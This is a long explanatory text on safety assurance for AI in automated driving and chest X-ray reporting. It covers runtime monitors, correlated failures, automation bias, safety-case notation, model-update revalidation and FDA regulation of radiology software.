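Runtime monitoring is simple for an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a set block of airspace. A conventional navigation system measures its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. Neither uses machine learning, so the safety claim doesn't depend on the AI. A car on a city street is harder to guard, because its safety depends on where other people are.

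### Monitors, fallbacks and redundant channels

The safeguards around a model can do three different jobs:

| | Job | At the crossing | For the chest X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitor** | Checks inputs or outputs and can block or flag them | Rejects a path that would hit something | Flags a draft that denies a pneumothorax when a separate detector has marked one |
| **Fallback** | Takes over when the monitor rejects an output | Brakes to a stop | Withholds the draft, so the radiologist writes the report unaided |
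| **Redundant channel** | Does the model's job separately, for comparison | A second perception system with its own sensors | A second radiologist who does not see the draft |

A runtime monitor's usefulness depends on what can safely happen after it detects a problem. Hospitals have a good fallback because radiologists can read scans without the software. An automated car can stop, but stopping on a motorway may cause a collision.

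Redundant channels need a rule for handling disagreements. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the car's classification of her kept changing between vehicle, bicycle and other object as it switched between sensors, so it never determined where she was heading.

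In a nuclear power plant, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in if conditions approach the edge of the safe range, and a shutdown system stops the plant if they go beyond it. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system makes shutdowns rarer, which matters because they are expensive.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a similar arrangement for cars. Suppose the main model identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and plans to drive over it. A conventional emergency brake would stop the car abruptly. A second AI system that treats every object as an obstacle could change lanes earlier, so the emergency brake would rarely have to act.

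### Checking a path and checking a report

A runtime monitor can use ordinary software to check a planned path for collisions if it has the positions of nearby objects. If a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead, the monitor rejects a plan to brake gently, because the car would need almost 17 metres to stop. The fallback brakes hard and stops the car in about 6 metres.

A monitor's calculation that the planned path is clear is easy to verify, but the monitor needs its own perception of pedestrians. Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". If the monitor takes its list of objects from a model that missed a pedestrian, it will wrongly find the path clear even though its calculation is correct.

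The monitor could use conventional sensors and software, which are easier to assure but perceive the world crudely. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing emergency braking systems helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. A monitor with its own machine-learning perception could detect more hazards, but it would have the same assurance problem as the main model. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that an arrangement with two different AI perception systems is only weakly assured, and they add a conventional backup.

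Ordinary software can confirm that a draft names the same side throughout, but checking whether the draft has missed a pneumothorax requires reading the X-ray, so the monitor has to be another image model or a person. Huang and colleagues, whose study of AI drafts in routine use also covered pneumothorax alerts, give sensitivities of 63% to 90% and specificities of 98% to 100% for commercial pneumothorax detectors.

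At the hypothetical hospital, ten of the model's draft reports each year wrongly state that the patient has no pneumothorax. The detector would catch six to nine of these ten if its errors were independent of the model's. At 98% specificity, it would also raise 198 false alarms among the 9,900 patients without a pneumothorax.

### When the model and its checker fail together

Whether two components fail together depends on how the checker does in the cases that the model misses:

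$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{model misses}) \times P(\text{checker misses} \mid \text{model misses})$$

Suppose the model misses 1 case in 1,000 and the checker misses 1 in 100. If their errors are independent, 1 case in 100,000 gets past both. If the checker instead misses half of the cases the model misses, 1 in 2,000 gets past both, which is 50 times as many.

A model and its checker can miss the same cases more often than their separate miss rates suggest, even if they share no parts or training data. Suppose one case in 500 is hard, perhaps because a van hides most of a pedestrian. The model misses half of the hard cases and no others, or 1 in 1,000 cases overall. The checker also misses half of the hard cases, plus just under 1% of the rest, or about 1 in 100 overall. If their misses are independent among the hard cases, both miss a quarter of those cases, or 1 in 2,000 overall.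 Multiplying their overall miss rates would give only about 1 in 100,000.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence that a drafting model's misses are hard cases. Their alert system, which relied on the model's drafts, missed nine of 33 urgent pneumothoraces. In eight of the nine, the radiologist had used words such as "small", "suspected" or "uncertain". A second image model would probably struggle with many of the same X-rays.

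Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to prove that two components fail independently, although engineers can gain modest confidence that they do. Developers can instead test the checker on cases that the model has missed. The checker would have to catch 59 out of 59 to support a claim that it overlooks at most 5% of such cases. If the model misses 1 hazardous case in 1,000, developers need about 59,000 hazardous cases to find 59 misses, and they need more if the model misses fewer.

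### Comparing repeated answers

One kind of monitor samples several answers from the model and checks them for contradictions. If the model describes a fire hydrant that isn't there, its next description of the same street may leave the hydrant out. This method doesn't need a correct answer for comparison, so it can run while the vehicle is driving.

*BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models can catch their own errors, using 500 images from Waymo's recorded drives. GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V each described every image three times. Each model then checked whether each sentence was supported by its other descriptions of the same image. GPT-4o accepted 59% of its own wrong sentences and LLaVA accepted 75%, though GPT-4o made so few errors that its figure is uncertain. LLaVA also rejected 11% of its correct sentences. The researchers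 conclude that models can improve their descriptions this way, but the gain was small. The share of correct sentences in LLaVA's descriptions rose from about 86% to 89%.

Omissions are a more serious problem. GPT-4o missed 22% of the road users that Waymo had labelled, LLaVA 44% and MiniCPM-V 74%. MiniCPM-V's figure is probably too high, because the researchers discarded long sentences, which this model often wrote. If none of the three descriptions mentions the pedestrian, they agree and the monitor flags nothing. If only one mentions her, the monitor may remove that sentence as unsupported, even though a single mention should be enough to slow the car at the crossing.

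Using a different model as the checker did not solve the problem. In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems* (Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o compared LLaVA's first list of road users with four later lists for 1,000 street images. The balanced accuracy was 53%, barely better than guessing. This figure is rough because the paper gives LLaVA's error rate as 92% in one place and 31% in another.

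The models also took about six seconds per response, and the car at the crossing travels 60 metres in that time. Newer models and faster hardware may shorten the delay, but the method would still not detect something that every answer omits.

### Abstaining when uncertain

A model can also abstain when it is uncertain and leave the case to a person. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for deciding when to abstain. Suppose a hospital has 199 X-rays with a confirmed pneumothorax, and the model scores each from 0 to 1 for the finding. The developer takes the tenth-lowest score as the threshold. The software may write "no pneumothorax" only if a new X-ray scores below that threshold. Otherwise it leaves the question to the radiologist.

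If the new patient does have a pneumothorax, her score is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking of the old and new scores together. The chance that it falls among the lowest ten is 10 in 200, or 5%. In general, with $n$ confirmed cases and the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold,

$$P(\text{software rules out a real pneumothorax}) \le \frac{k}{n+1}$$

This guarantee holds for good and bad models, but bad ones abstain more often. If 40% of the 9,900 patients without a pneumothorax score at or above the threshold, the radiologist gets no answer for 3,960 of them. A stricter guarantee also requires more confirmed cases, at least 999 for a limit of 1 in 1,000.

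The method assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that the old and new cases are equally likely to have arrived in any order. A new X-ray machine or a shift from outpatients to intensive care patients can break this assumption. Driving fits it particularly poorly, because consecutive camera images resemble each other and the car's own actions affect what it encounters next.

The 5% error rate is also an average over patients and over possible sets of confirmed cases. An unlucky set of 199 cases could leave the true rate near 8%. If a quarter of pneumothoraces are small and all the errors occur in those, the software wrongly rules out 20% of the small ones while the overall rate stays at 5%.

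*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a monitor that compares images by their embedding vectors. In a simple navigation task, the monitor correctly identified in every run whether a vehicle had reached one place and then another. Conformal calibration made the monitor more conservative about missed detections without much change in its overall agreement with the ground truth. The result demonstrates the technique, but a city street is far more varied, so it provides little evidence about how the monitor would handle hidden pedestrians.

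### Vision-language models as monitors

A VLM can monitor another perception system. Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu (2025), in *Fighting AI with AI*, propose a set of tools called SemaLens to do this. In their example, an experimental NASA rover must follow a path until it reaches a traffic cone. Software turns this requirement into a formal rule about the order of events. The VLM CLIP then compares each camera image with captions for "on path" and "cone encounter". The monitor counts a caption as true if its similarity to the image exceeds 0.4, and checks the resulting sequence against the rule.

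Runtime monitors that use vision-language models let engineers write requirements in words instead of pixels. For example, a rule might require a car to slow to 20 km/h within two seconds of a pedestrian appearing at a crossing. The deadline lets the monitor report a failure if the car has not slowed in time. If a rule requires a rover to reach a cone but sets no deadline, the monitor can confirm success but cannot report a failure while the rover could still reach the cone.

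Mavridou and colleagues present SemaLens as a research idea and report no accuracy figures. They note that VLMs still struggle with complex spatial relationships, such as whether a person is behind a van or in front of it. Even if the monitor's logic is exact, its result depends on whether CLIP recognises the pedestrian, and CLIP performed poorly on Cheng and Li's street scenes. Searching the driving model's reasoning trace for the word "pedestrian" would be no safer, because the trace may not reflect what determined the path.

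### What human review depends on

A person is often the last safeguard, such as the driver supervising a level 2 car or the radiologist signing a report. This safeguard works only if the reviewer has enough time, sees the relevant evidence, can recognise the error, and is not swayed by the model's output.

Drivers have very little time to intervene. At the crossing, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to notice the problem and brake is too late. Drivers also get almost no practice at intervening. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 10,000 miles, and the model misses one in 100. The driver then has to intervene for a missed pedestrian once every million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would wait 83 years on average for this to happen, and every trip without a miss is a reason to trust the car. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation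 typically either ignore it or trust it completely. The Uber car had a safety driver, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone.

Radiologists have more time, but manufacturers sell drafting software largely because it saves time. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, found that drafts cut the median time for a chest CT report from 573 to 435 seconds. They timed readers from opening the case to signing the report, so the study cannot show whether readers saved time on typing or on examining the images.

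Software affects where radiologists look, even though they can see the whole image. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes a study of breast X-rays (mammograms) in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas it flagged and less at the rest of the breast. This helps when the flags are right, but no flag draws attention to a finding that the software missed. The drafts in the CT study had a similar weakness, because the software highlighted abnormal findings in the text and could not highlight one that the text left out.

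A reviewer who has already settled on an explanation can see contrary evidence and still make the wrong decision. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the 1989 Kegworth air crash, which killed 47 people. Several instruments correctly showed a fault in the left engine, but the pilots had concluded that the fault was in the right engine and shut that one down.

### How wrong advice affects radiologists

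Experiments with mammograms have measured automation bias directly. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study from July 2026 in which ten readers interpreted 60 cases with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found 71% without AI but only 39% with it. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, since the readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to *Automation bias in action* by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

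Eye-tracking showed that the readers fixated on these images slightly less often and more briefly, averaging 0.54 seconds per fixation instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to explain the whole drop, so the readers probably looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them.

In an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists received suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

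These experiments used far more wrong advice than a good product would give, and they tested ratings and marked regions instead of full reports. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent text could worsen automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

The CT study did use full drafts, and the researchers planted one to three errors in half of them. The signed reports contained 0.27 clinically significant errors on average with the drafts and 0.38 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With three readers and 20 scans, the study was too small to show that radiologists stay vigilant. Several of its authors work for a radiology AI company.

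Explaining a biased AI model's output may not help clinicians much. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a study in which clinicians with a biased model were right 61.7% of the time. Adding explanations raised this to 63.9%, but the improvement was not significant. Replacing the human reviewer with an AI agent does not remove the problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) found that such agents' deference to false findings depended on the stated source.

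### Errors that only a reviewer catches

Supporters of human review can reply that reviewers catch errors that the model cannot, and the mammography experiments partly support this. When the AI raised a false alarm, the readers correctly cleared 39% of the cases, compared with 21% when they worked alone. The study of where radiologists look also found that AI support made cancer detection more accurate, according to its publisher, the radiology society RSNA (2025).

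*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance multiplied pathologists' odds of a correct diagnosis by about 2.5. Pathologists made an error by following wrong AI advice in only 0.2% of observations.

AI assistance can benefit patients on average while making the reviewer a weaker safeguard when the model is wrong, because a good model is usually right. Suppose an AI misses 5% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those cancers falls by 32 percentage points. The overall loss is only 1.6 points, which a modest gain on the other 95% would outweigh. If a safety case relies on the reviewer to catch the model's errors, the protection it can claim depends on how well the reviewer performs when the model is wrong.

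How much work is left for the reviewer also matters. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation* cites a test in which Tanno and colleagues found 0.29 clinically significant errors per AI report and 0.10 per original report. Reviewers would have to remove about two thirds of the AI reports' errors, without adding any, to match the reports written without AI.

A newer comparison is more favourable. In *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a review of earlier studies, raters identified missed findings in 18.5% of evaluations of AI chest X-ray reports and 17.8% of evaluations of radiologists' reports. The AI and the radiologist would both miss something in only about 3% of cases if their misses were independent, but a second reading would add almost nothing if the misses fell on the same X-rays.

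An alert system can catch some findings that human readers miss. During the study by Huang and colleagues, an emergency department sent home a patient with a large pneumothorax after a preliminary reading missed it. A senior radiologist noticed it on a second reading, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. The alert system had identified the case, but it was running in the background and the clinicians could not see its alerts.

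A hospital can preserve this benefit by having the radiologist record the main findings before opening the draft. At the invented hospital, the radiologist alone misses eight pneumothoraces in 100 and the model misses ten. If their errors were independent, both would miss fewer than one in 100, although small pneumothoraces would probably raise that number. The hospital would lose part of the time saving, so it might use this order only for the few findings that can kill within hours. A supervising driver cannot assess each street before the car acts, so the car needs an automatic backup that works even when no one is watching the road.

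## The safety case and its upkeep after changes

Test results, runtime monitors and human reviewers each address part of the risk. A safety case has to combine them into one argument that the whole product is acceptably safe, and the manufacturer must update that argument whenever the model changes.

### Goal Structuring Notation

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines the notation. Its basic elements are:

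| Element | What it contains | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The car yields to pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles. |
| Strategy | The way a goal breaks down into smaller goals | Argue separately that the car detects her, plans to stop and brakes. |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The report on 30,000 simulated approaches |
| Context | Definitions and operating conditions | City streets, up to 50 km/h, software version 4 |
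| Assumption | A statement that the argument relies on but does not support | The brakes meet their specification. |
| Justification | The reason for choosing a strategy | A car that does all three in time stops before it reaches her. |

Arrows lead from the top goal through strategies and smaller goals down to the solutions. Context, assumptions and justifications sit beside the elements they apply to. Adelard, which makes safety-case software, notes that an assumption can also mark an issue another party has to address. The brake supplier, for example, may address it in its own safety case.

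### Complete diagrams and sound arguments

A GSN diagram looks complete when every branch ends in a solution, and software can check this. But the argument is sound only if the evidence is correct and supports the goals above it, which someone who understands the system has to judge. For example, simulations that show every pedestrian in full view don't support a goal about half-hidden pedestrians, even if the diagram looks complete.

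Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died. He warned that a diagram whose top goal is that the aircraft is safe can lead the people who draw it to gather support for a conclusion they have already assumed.

Looking for defeaters works against this tendency. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or an inference. A recording of the car passing a pedestrian at full speed would count directly against the claim that it yields. A simulator fault that left some collisions uncounted would cast doubt on the evidence. If all 30,000 approaches used white vans, the inference from the evidence to the claim would be weak, even if the evidence were correct and the claim true.

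The manufacturer can answer a defeater by adding evidence or narrowing the claim. If it can do neither, it should withdraw the claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists dialectic notation among the changes, so engineers can now draw a goal and a challenge to it in the same diagram.

### RAISE and passengers' instructions

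Passengers can give a vision-language-action (VLA) model instructions that are dangerous to follow. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) argue that existing methods for building automated driving safety cases do not address this hazard. They propose a method called RAISE and apply it to SimLingo, a research model that uses camera images to drive in the CARLA simulator and generates text commentary on its driving.

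RAISE starts with the kind of hazard analysis that car makers use under ISO 26262. The analysis covered five functions of SimLingo, including reaching its destination and rejecting dangerous instructions, and nine driving scenarios: intersections, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing. The researchers worked out how each function could fail and what would result in each scenario. They then rated the severity, likelihood and controllability of the result and set a safety goal for each of the most serious hazards. For example, if the car obeyed "reverse" without checking behind it, it could run someone over.

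Yu and colleagues add "safe events" to the ordinary hazard analysis, which covers only what can go wrong. Safe events record what should happen when the car follows a safe instruction in each scenario, and they have no risk ratings. They matter because a car that refused every instruction would never follow a dangerous one, but it would be useless to passengers and sometimes unsafe, for example if a passenger shouted "stop" after noticing a pedestrian that the model had missed.

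Whether an instruction is safe depends on the scene, since "overtake" may be fine on an empty road and deadly at a crossing. RAISE therefore has two argument patterns, which are reusable GSN diagrams with placeholders for system-specific details. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Each breaks its claim down by scenario. The patterns also draw on scenarios from LMDrive, another driving model, to make them more general.

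An algorithm sets out how to build the whole safety case:

1. Collect the documents that describe the driving system.
2. Choose a method of risk assessment and apply it.
3. Build a library of argument patterns from the scenarios of several driving systems.
4. Write the top-level argument from the results of the risk assessment.
5. Fill in each pattern with those results and refine the safety case.
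6. For every goal at the bottom of the diagram, find suitable evidence in the system's documents and link it to the goal.

The last step is the weakest because the algorithm does not specify what to do if no suitable evidence exists. The algorithm also has no step for finding defeaters. An engineer who follows it literally could complete the diagram by attaching the nearest available document to each goal, even if the resulting argument is poor. However, Yu and colleagues expect the goals to reveal missing safety requirements, so a careful engineer could leave an unsupported goal open.

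The top goal in the safety case for SimLingo is that the model is sufficiently safe to use. The goals below it include rejecting dangerous instructions and accepting safe ones. The context includes the CARLA simulator in which the model runs, its reliance on a camera, and the randomly behaving vehicles and pedestrians with which it shares the road.

The goal of rejecting dangerous instructions adds less protection than it seems to, because it depends on the same perception as the driving. Suppose a passenger says "keep going, we're late" as the car approaches the parked van. The model has to detect the pedestrian to recognise the danger. If it misses her, it will probably accept the instruction, but it probably wouldn't have slowed down without the instruction either. The nine scenarios also mostly describe the car's manoeuvres, so the analysis includes a hidden pedestrian only if an analyst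 thinks to add one.

### What results from CARLA can support

The CARLA Leaderboard tests driving systems on set routes with varied traffic, locations and weather. Good results support a claim about how SimLingo drives in CARLA, the only setting its safety case covers. Nobody can be injured in a simulator, so the case is best read as practice for an argument about real roads.

Extending the claim to a real street would require evidence that the simulator and its pedestrians are realistic enough. Pedestrians who move at random are a particular weakness because they will seldom step out from behind a van just as the car arrives. Even a long series of simulated drives may therefore contain few tests of the situation at the crossing.

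A combined score can also hide the most serious failures. Suppose hitting a pedestrian halves a car's score for that route. A car that completes 100 routes and hits a pedestrian on two of them still has an average score of 99 out of 100.

CARLA is better suited to finding defeaters than to supporting the top goal, because failures in the simulator are more informative than successes. If SimLingo reverses into a simulated pedestrian because a passenger told it to, developers have good reason to doubt that it would refuse on a real street, even though the simulator is crude.

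### Templates for systems that change

RAISE deals with one kind of hazard in one kind of system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates for AI systems in general. The templates use the claims, arguments and evidence notation instead of GSN, but the two express much the same thing.

The researchers reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% connected safety claims to monitoring and governance after release. Many studies claimed that a system was no worse than a baseline without establishing how safe that baseline was. The templates therefore require authors to state any baseline and threshold they use, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the events that call for a new check.

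One safety case template is for systems that change often. Its top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. This claim is supported by a controlled update procedure, a comparison with the previous version, safety indicators that stay within preset limits, and a record of who approved the release. RAISE has no such template, although Yu and colleagues plan to adapt their algorithm to changing scenarios.

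Lee and colleagues demonstrate another template on a government system for evaluating tenders, in which GPT-4o replaced one of two human reviewers. On 200 synthetic tenders, the reviews were inconsistent in 2.8% of cases with GPT-4o and 3.0% with two people. Lee and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system. But the difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender, and two reviewers can agree on a wrong score. Agreement can mislead in radiology too, because a radiologist who signs every draft without reading it would always agree with the model.

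### A safety case for the chest X-ray

The top claim of a compact safety case for the drafting software could be that radiologists who use the drafts miss no more pneumothoraces than radiologists who work without them. The context is frontal chest X-rays of adult emergency patients, a named version of the model, and a radiologist who reads each image before signing the report. One assumption is that every X-ray belongs to the right patient. A full safety case would also cover false alarms and other dangerous findings.

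| Subclaim | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|
| **Hazards:** The manufacturer has identified how a draft can lead to a missed pneumothorax. | A hazard analysis under ISO 14971, compared with errors in real drafts | The analysis omits an unfamiliar error, such as a reference to an earlier X-ray that does not exist. |
| **Detection:** The drafts report at least 95% of pneumothoraces, on the correct side. | Tests on private X-rays from several hospitals, with separate results for small pneumothoraces and for each patient group | Radiologists chose the positive cases, so the test leaves out those that radiologists tend to miss. |
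| **Grounding:** What the draft states about pneumothorax depends on the relevant part of the image. | Tests with matched X-rays that have opposite findings | The model responds to chest drains instead of the air itself. |
| **Correction:** A separate detector and the radiologist together correct at least 60% of drafts that wrongly deny a pneumothorax. | Tests of the detector on the model's own misses, and a reader study with planted errors | Radiologists read more carefully in a study than on a night shift. |
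| **Monitoring:** The manufacturer would notice a rise in missed pneumothoraces and withdraw the software promptly. | A trial in which the manufacturer adds known errors to the monitoring data | The monitoring treats the signed report as correct. |

Suppose evidence supports all five subclaims. Of 100 pneumothoraces, the model misses five, and the detector and radiologist correct three of those misses. The other two reach the emergency doctor. Without software, the invented hospital's radiologists miss eight, so the top claim seems to follow.

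The top claim does not follow from the subclaims, because a radiologist can also remove a correct finding from a draft. If radiologists do this in seven of the 95 correct drafts, perhaps because the pneumothorax is faint, the total rises to nine. The top claim would then be false even though every subclaim is true. The manufacturer can close this gap by adding a limit on wrongly removed findings and including correct drafts in the reader study.

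### When the supplier updates the image encoder

Suppose the supplier of the underlying model replaces its image encoder with a newer one and adds a matching projector. The language model and the prompt stay the same, so the drafts read much as before, but the language model now receives different vectors for every X-ray.

The detection and grounding claims lose their support because the evidence for them came from a model the product no longer contains. The new encoder might blur the thin line of a small pneumothorax, or react more strongly to letters printed on the image. The manufacturer has to repeat the tests with matched X-rays and the detection tests, including those for small pneumothoraces, the correct side and each patient group.

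Part of the support for the correction claim remains. The separate detector has not changed, but the manufacturer tested it on the old model's misses, and the new model may miss different patients, so the manufacturer has to repeat that test. The reader study may still apply if the new model's errors look like the old ones to a radiologist. If the new errors are more convincing, the manufacturer needs a new study.

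If the software abstains when a score passes a threshold, the manufacturer has to recalculate that threshold, because the new encoder changes the scores. The hazard analysis probably needs only a review. The monitoring procedures can stay, but they need a new baseline, and the records have to distinguish the two versions.

A manufacturer might hope to skip most of this work if average accuracy has not changed. Some invented results for 1,000 patients with a pneumothorax show why it should not:

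| | Large pneumothoraces missed (of 750) | Small pneumothoraces missed (of 250) | Total missed | Still missed after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 20 | 30 | 50 | 22 |
| New encoder | 5 | 45 | 50 | 28 |

Both versions find 95% of pneumothoraces. The last column is based on the assumption that the radiologist's review corrects 80% of the missed large ones but only 40% of the missed small ones, which are harder for people to detect too. With the new encoder, 28 patients go undiagnosed instead of 22, an increase of 27%, because more of the missed pneumothoraces are small.

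The update template from Lee and colleagues requires no statistically significant decline in safety from the previous version, which is easier to satisfy with a smaller test set. This update could pass even if the manufacturer analysed small pneumothoraces separately. In a standard test that treats the two sets of results as independent, the increase from 30 to 45 misses has a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

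It would be safer to require evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin, such as two percentage points for small pneumothoraces. Lee and colleagues use such a margin in another template. The manufacturer should also compare the two versions image by image and have radiologists examine every case that the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

After an encoder update, a car maker would similarly have to repeat the matched scenes with and without the pedestrian, the closed-loop tests, and any tests of whether the trace influences the path.

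A manufacturer can keep the safety case current after a model update only if it knows about the update. Lee and colleagues point out that suppliers of proprietary models may change them without notice. The manufacturer therefore needs its own fixed copy of the model or a contract that covers updates.

### Changes that the FDA authorises in advance

In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a cleared device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission. A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) can remove this requirement for changes the manufacturer can foresee. The plan describes each change, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses its benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the results meet the plan's criteria.

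Some changes to a VLM could fit well in a change plan written in advance. The manufacturer might plan to retrain the model on X-rays from more hospitals, adapt it to a new make of X-ray machine, or adjust the score at which it abstains. Each change has a limited purpose, and the manufacturer can specify the tests beforehand. The plan might allow a retrained version only if its sensitivity for small pneumothoraces falls by no more than two percentage points and its false alarms stay within a similar limit.

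An encoder update is a borderline case. A plan to retrain the existing encoder on sharper images could be specific enough, but a plan to adopt whatever encoder the supplier releases next probably wouldn't be, because neither the manufacturer nor the FDA would know what they were assessing. Extending the software to children or removing the radiologist's review would change the intended use, so those changes belong in a new submission.

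The effects of even modest changes are harder to contain in VLMs. Retraining a pneumothorax detector can affect only its answers about pneumothorax, but retraining a report-drafting model to describe pneumothorax better may also change what it writes about the heart. The plan therefore has to include tests of whole drafts.

A PCCP also sets the tests before anyone knows how the new version will fail. If retraining caused the model to report comparisons with earlier X-rays that don't exist, a test of sensitivity would not detect it. The plan should therefore require the manufacturer to search for new kinds of error and to return to the FDA if it finds a serious one.

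### Harrison.ai's petition

In October 2025 the consultancy Rubrum Advising petitioned the FDA on behalf of Harrison.ai for a much broader exception, which would exempt some radiology software from 510(k) review. The petition covered software that detects or diagnoses disease or identifies urgent cases, but not software that drafts reports. A company would generally qualify if it already had one clearance for detection or diagnosis software, or, for urgent-case software, one clearance of that type. In return, companies would have to monitor their products after release and supply them only to sites that train users.

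Harrison.ai's main argument is that patients are going without useful software. *Closing the AI Innovation Gap* says doctors abroad can use a tool that checks for more than 100 findings at once, while American doctors cannot. The company has nine FDA clearances covering 13 uses. At that rate, reaching 100 would take about 70 clearances in total. Carey's earlier article on the petition reports a related complaint, that manufacturers often cut down their products for the American market.

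The radiology societies were more cautious. The Radiological Society of North America (2026) opposed the petition, arguing that success with one product does not guarantee success with another and that AI can miss a finding without any sign of a malfunction. It wants the FDA to make PCCPs mandatory and companies to publish detailed version histories.

The American College of Radiology (2026) instead set out conditions in case the FDA granted the petition. It wanted companies to have a clearance for the same type of device and a related kind of image. It said clearance of a narrow detector should not count toward a product built on a general-purpose foundation model, unless that product did a similarly narrow task. The college also reported its members' concern that hospitals would have to do more unpaid checking, which small practices could not afford.

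The FDA denied the petition on 1 April 2026. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency reasoned that a clearance shows that one device is equivalent to another, not that its maker can develop the next device well. It added that different tasks need different data and tests, and that the petition would have let manufacturers design their own monitoring plans without giving the FDA a way to evaluate them. *This Week at FDA* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the agency also argued it had no legal power to grant the exemption.

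Harrison.ai had also argued that radiologists readily notice changes in how such software performs. The FDA replied that the correct diagnosis may not be known when it is needed. After a suspicious mammogram, for example, a doctor often needs a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

Over several years, the FDA put every submission for one type of detection or diagnosis software on hold, for reasons that included problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had a clearance. The FDA cites this as evidence that experience with one product does not carry over to the next, while Harrison.ai cites it to suggest that the requirements themselves should be reconsidered. The figure alone cannot settle this disagreement. It would help to know how many of the holds uncovered a product that performed badly and how many only led to better paperwork.

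The FDA suggested predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) as an alternative. Harrison.ai replied that PCCPs do not solve its main problem, the evidence needed to initially bring a product that detects many findings to market. It wants the FDA to accept tests of the software alone in place of reader studies, because clinicians check the output anyway. The American College of Radiology suggested something similar for software that only qualified readers may use.

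That proposal is risky for report drafting. The mammography experiments showed that readers can overlook cancers the AI missed, even ones they would have found without it. A test of the software alone would count the AI's misses but not their effect on the readers. The company's case for accepting good clinical data from other countries is stronger, provided the patients and X-ray machines are similar.

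### Monitoring after release

Once hospitals use the software, its maker can monitor measures such as how often radiologists change the drafts, how long reporting takes and how often the software fails to return a result. The American College of Radiology (2025) also recommends tracking missed urgent findings and comparing error rates between groups of patients.

The college runs a national registry called Assess-AI. It collects the software's outputs, the version number, examination details and the radiologist's final report, but not the images. Its main measure is concordance, the share of cases in which the software and the final report agree. Hospitals can compare their own results with national figures and investigate the disagreements.

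For drafting software, concordance doesn't reveal errors that radiologists fail to correct, because the final report starts out as the draft. At the invented hospital, ten of the model's drafts a year wrongly state that there is no pneumothorax. The radiologists correct eight, which the registry would record as disagreements, and sign two unchanged, which it would record as agreements. If the radiologists become less careful and correct only five, the software appears to have improved because disagreements fall from eight to five, but the number of wrong reports rises from two to five.

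The overall figure also barely changes when rare errors increase. Eight disagreements in 10,000 X-rays give a concordance of 99.92%, and 16 give 99.84%. The hospital has to track pneumothorax separately, and even then it needs time to detect a change. If an update doubled the disagreements from eight to 16 a year, the hospital would expect eight in the first six months instead of four. But even at the old rate, eight or more would occur by chance in about one in 20 such periods. A registry with 100 similar hospitals would expect about 31 a week instead of 15, and could detect the change within a week or two. However, pooled figures could hide a problem that affects only one hospital's X-ray machine.

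Software usually has to read the final reports to check whether they agree with the AI, and it can misinterpret them. The college therefore recommends that experts review the disagreements. This review would not uncover cases in which the draft and the signed report are both wrong. The college also notes that a radiologist cannot easily check some outputs, such as a score for future risk, which may take years to prove right or wrong.

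Voluntary reports do not fill these gaps. The FDA's database of device problems, MAUDE, depends on someone noticing an error and reporting it. According to the American College of Radiology, radiologists who disagree with an AI result usually write their own conclusion without reporting the disagreement.

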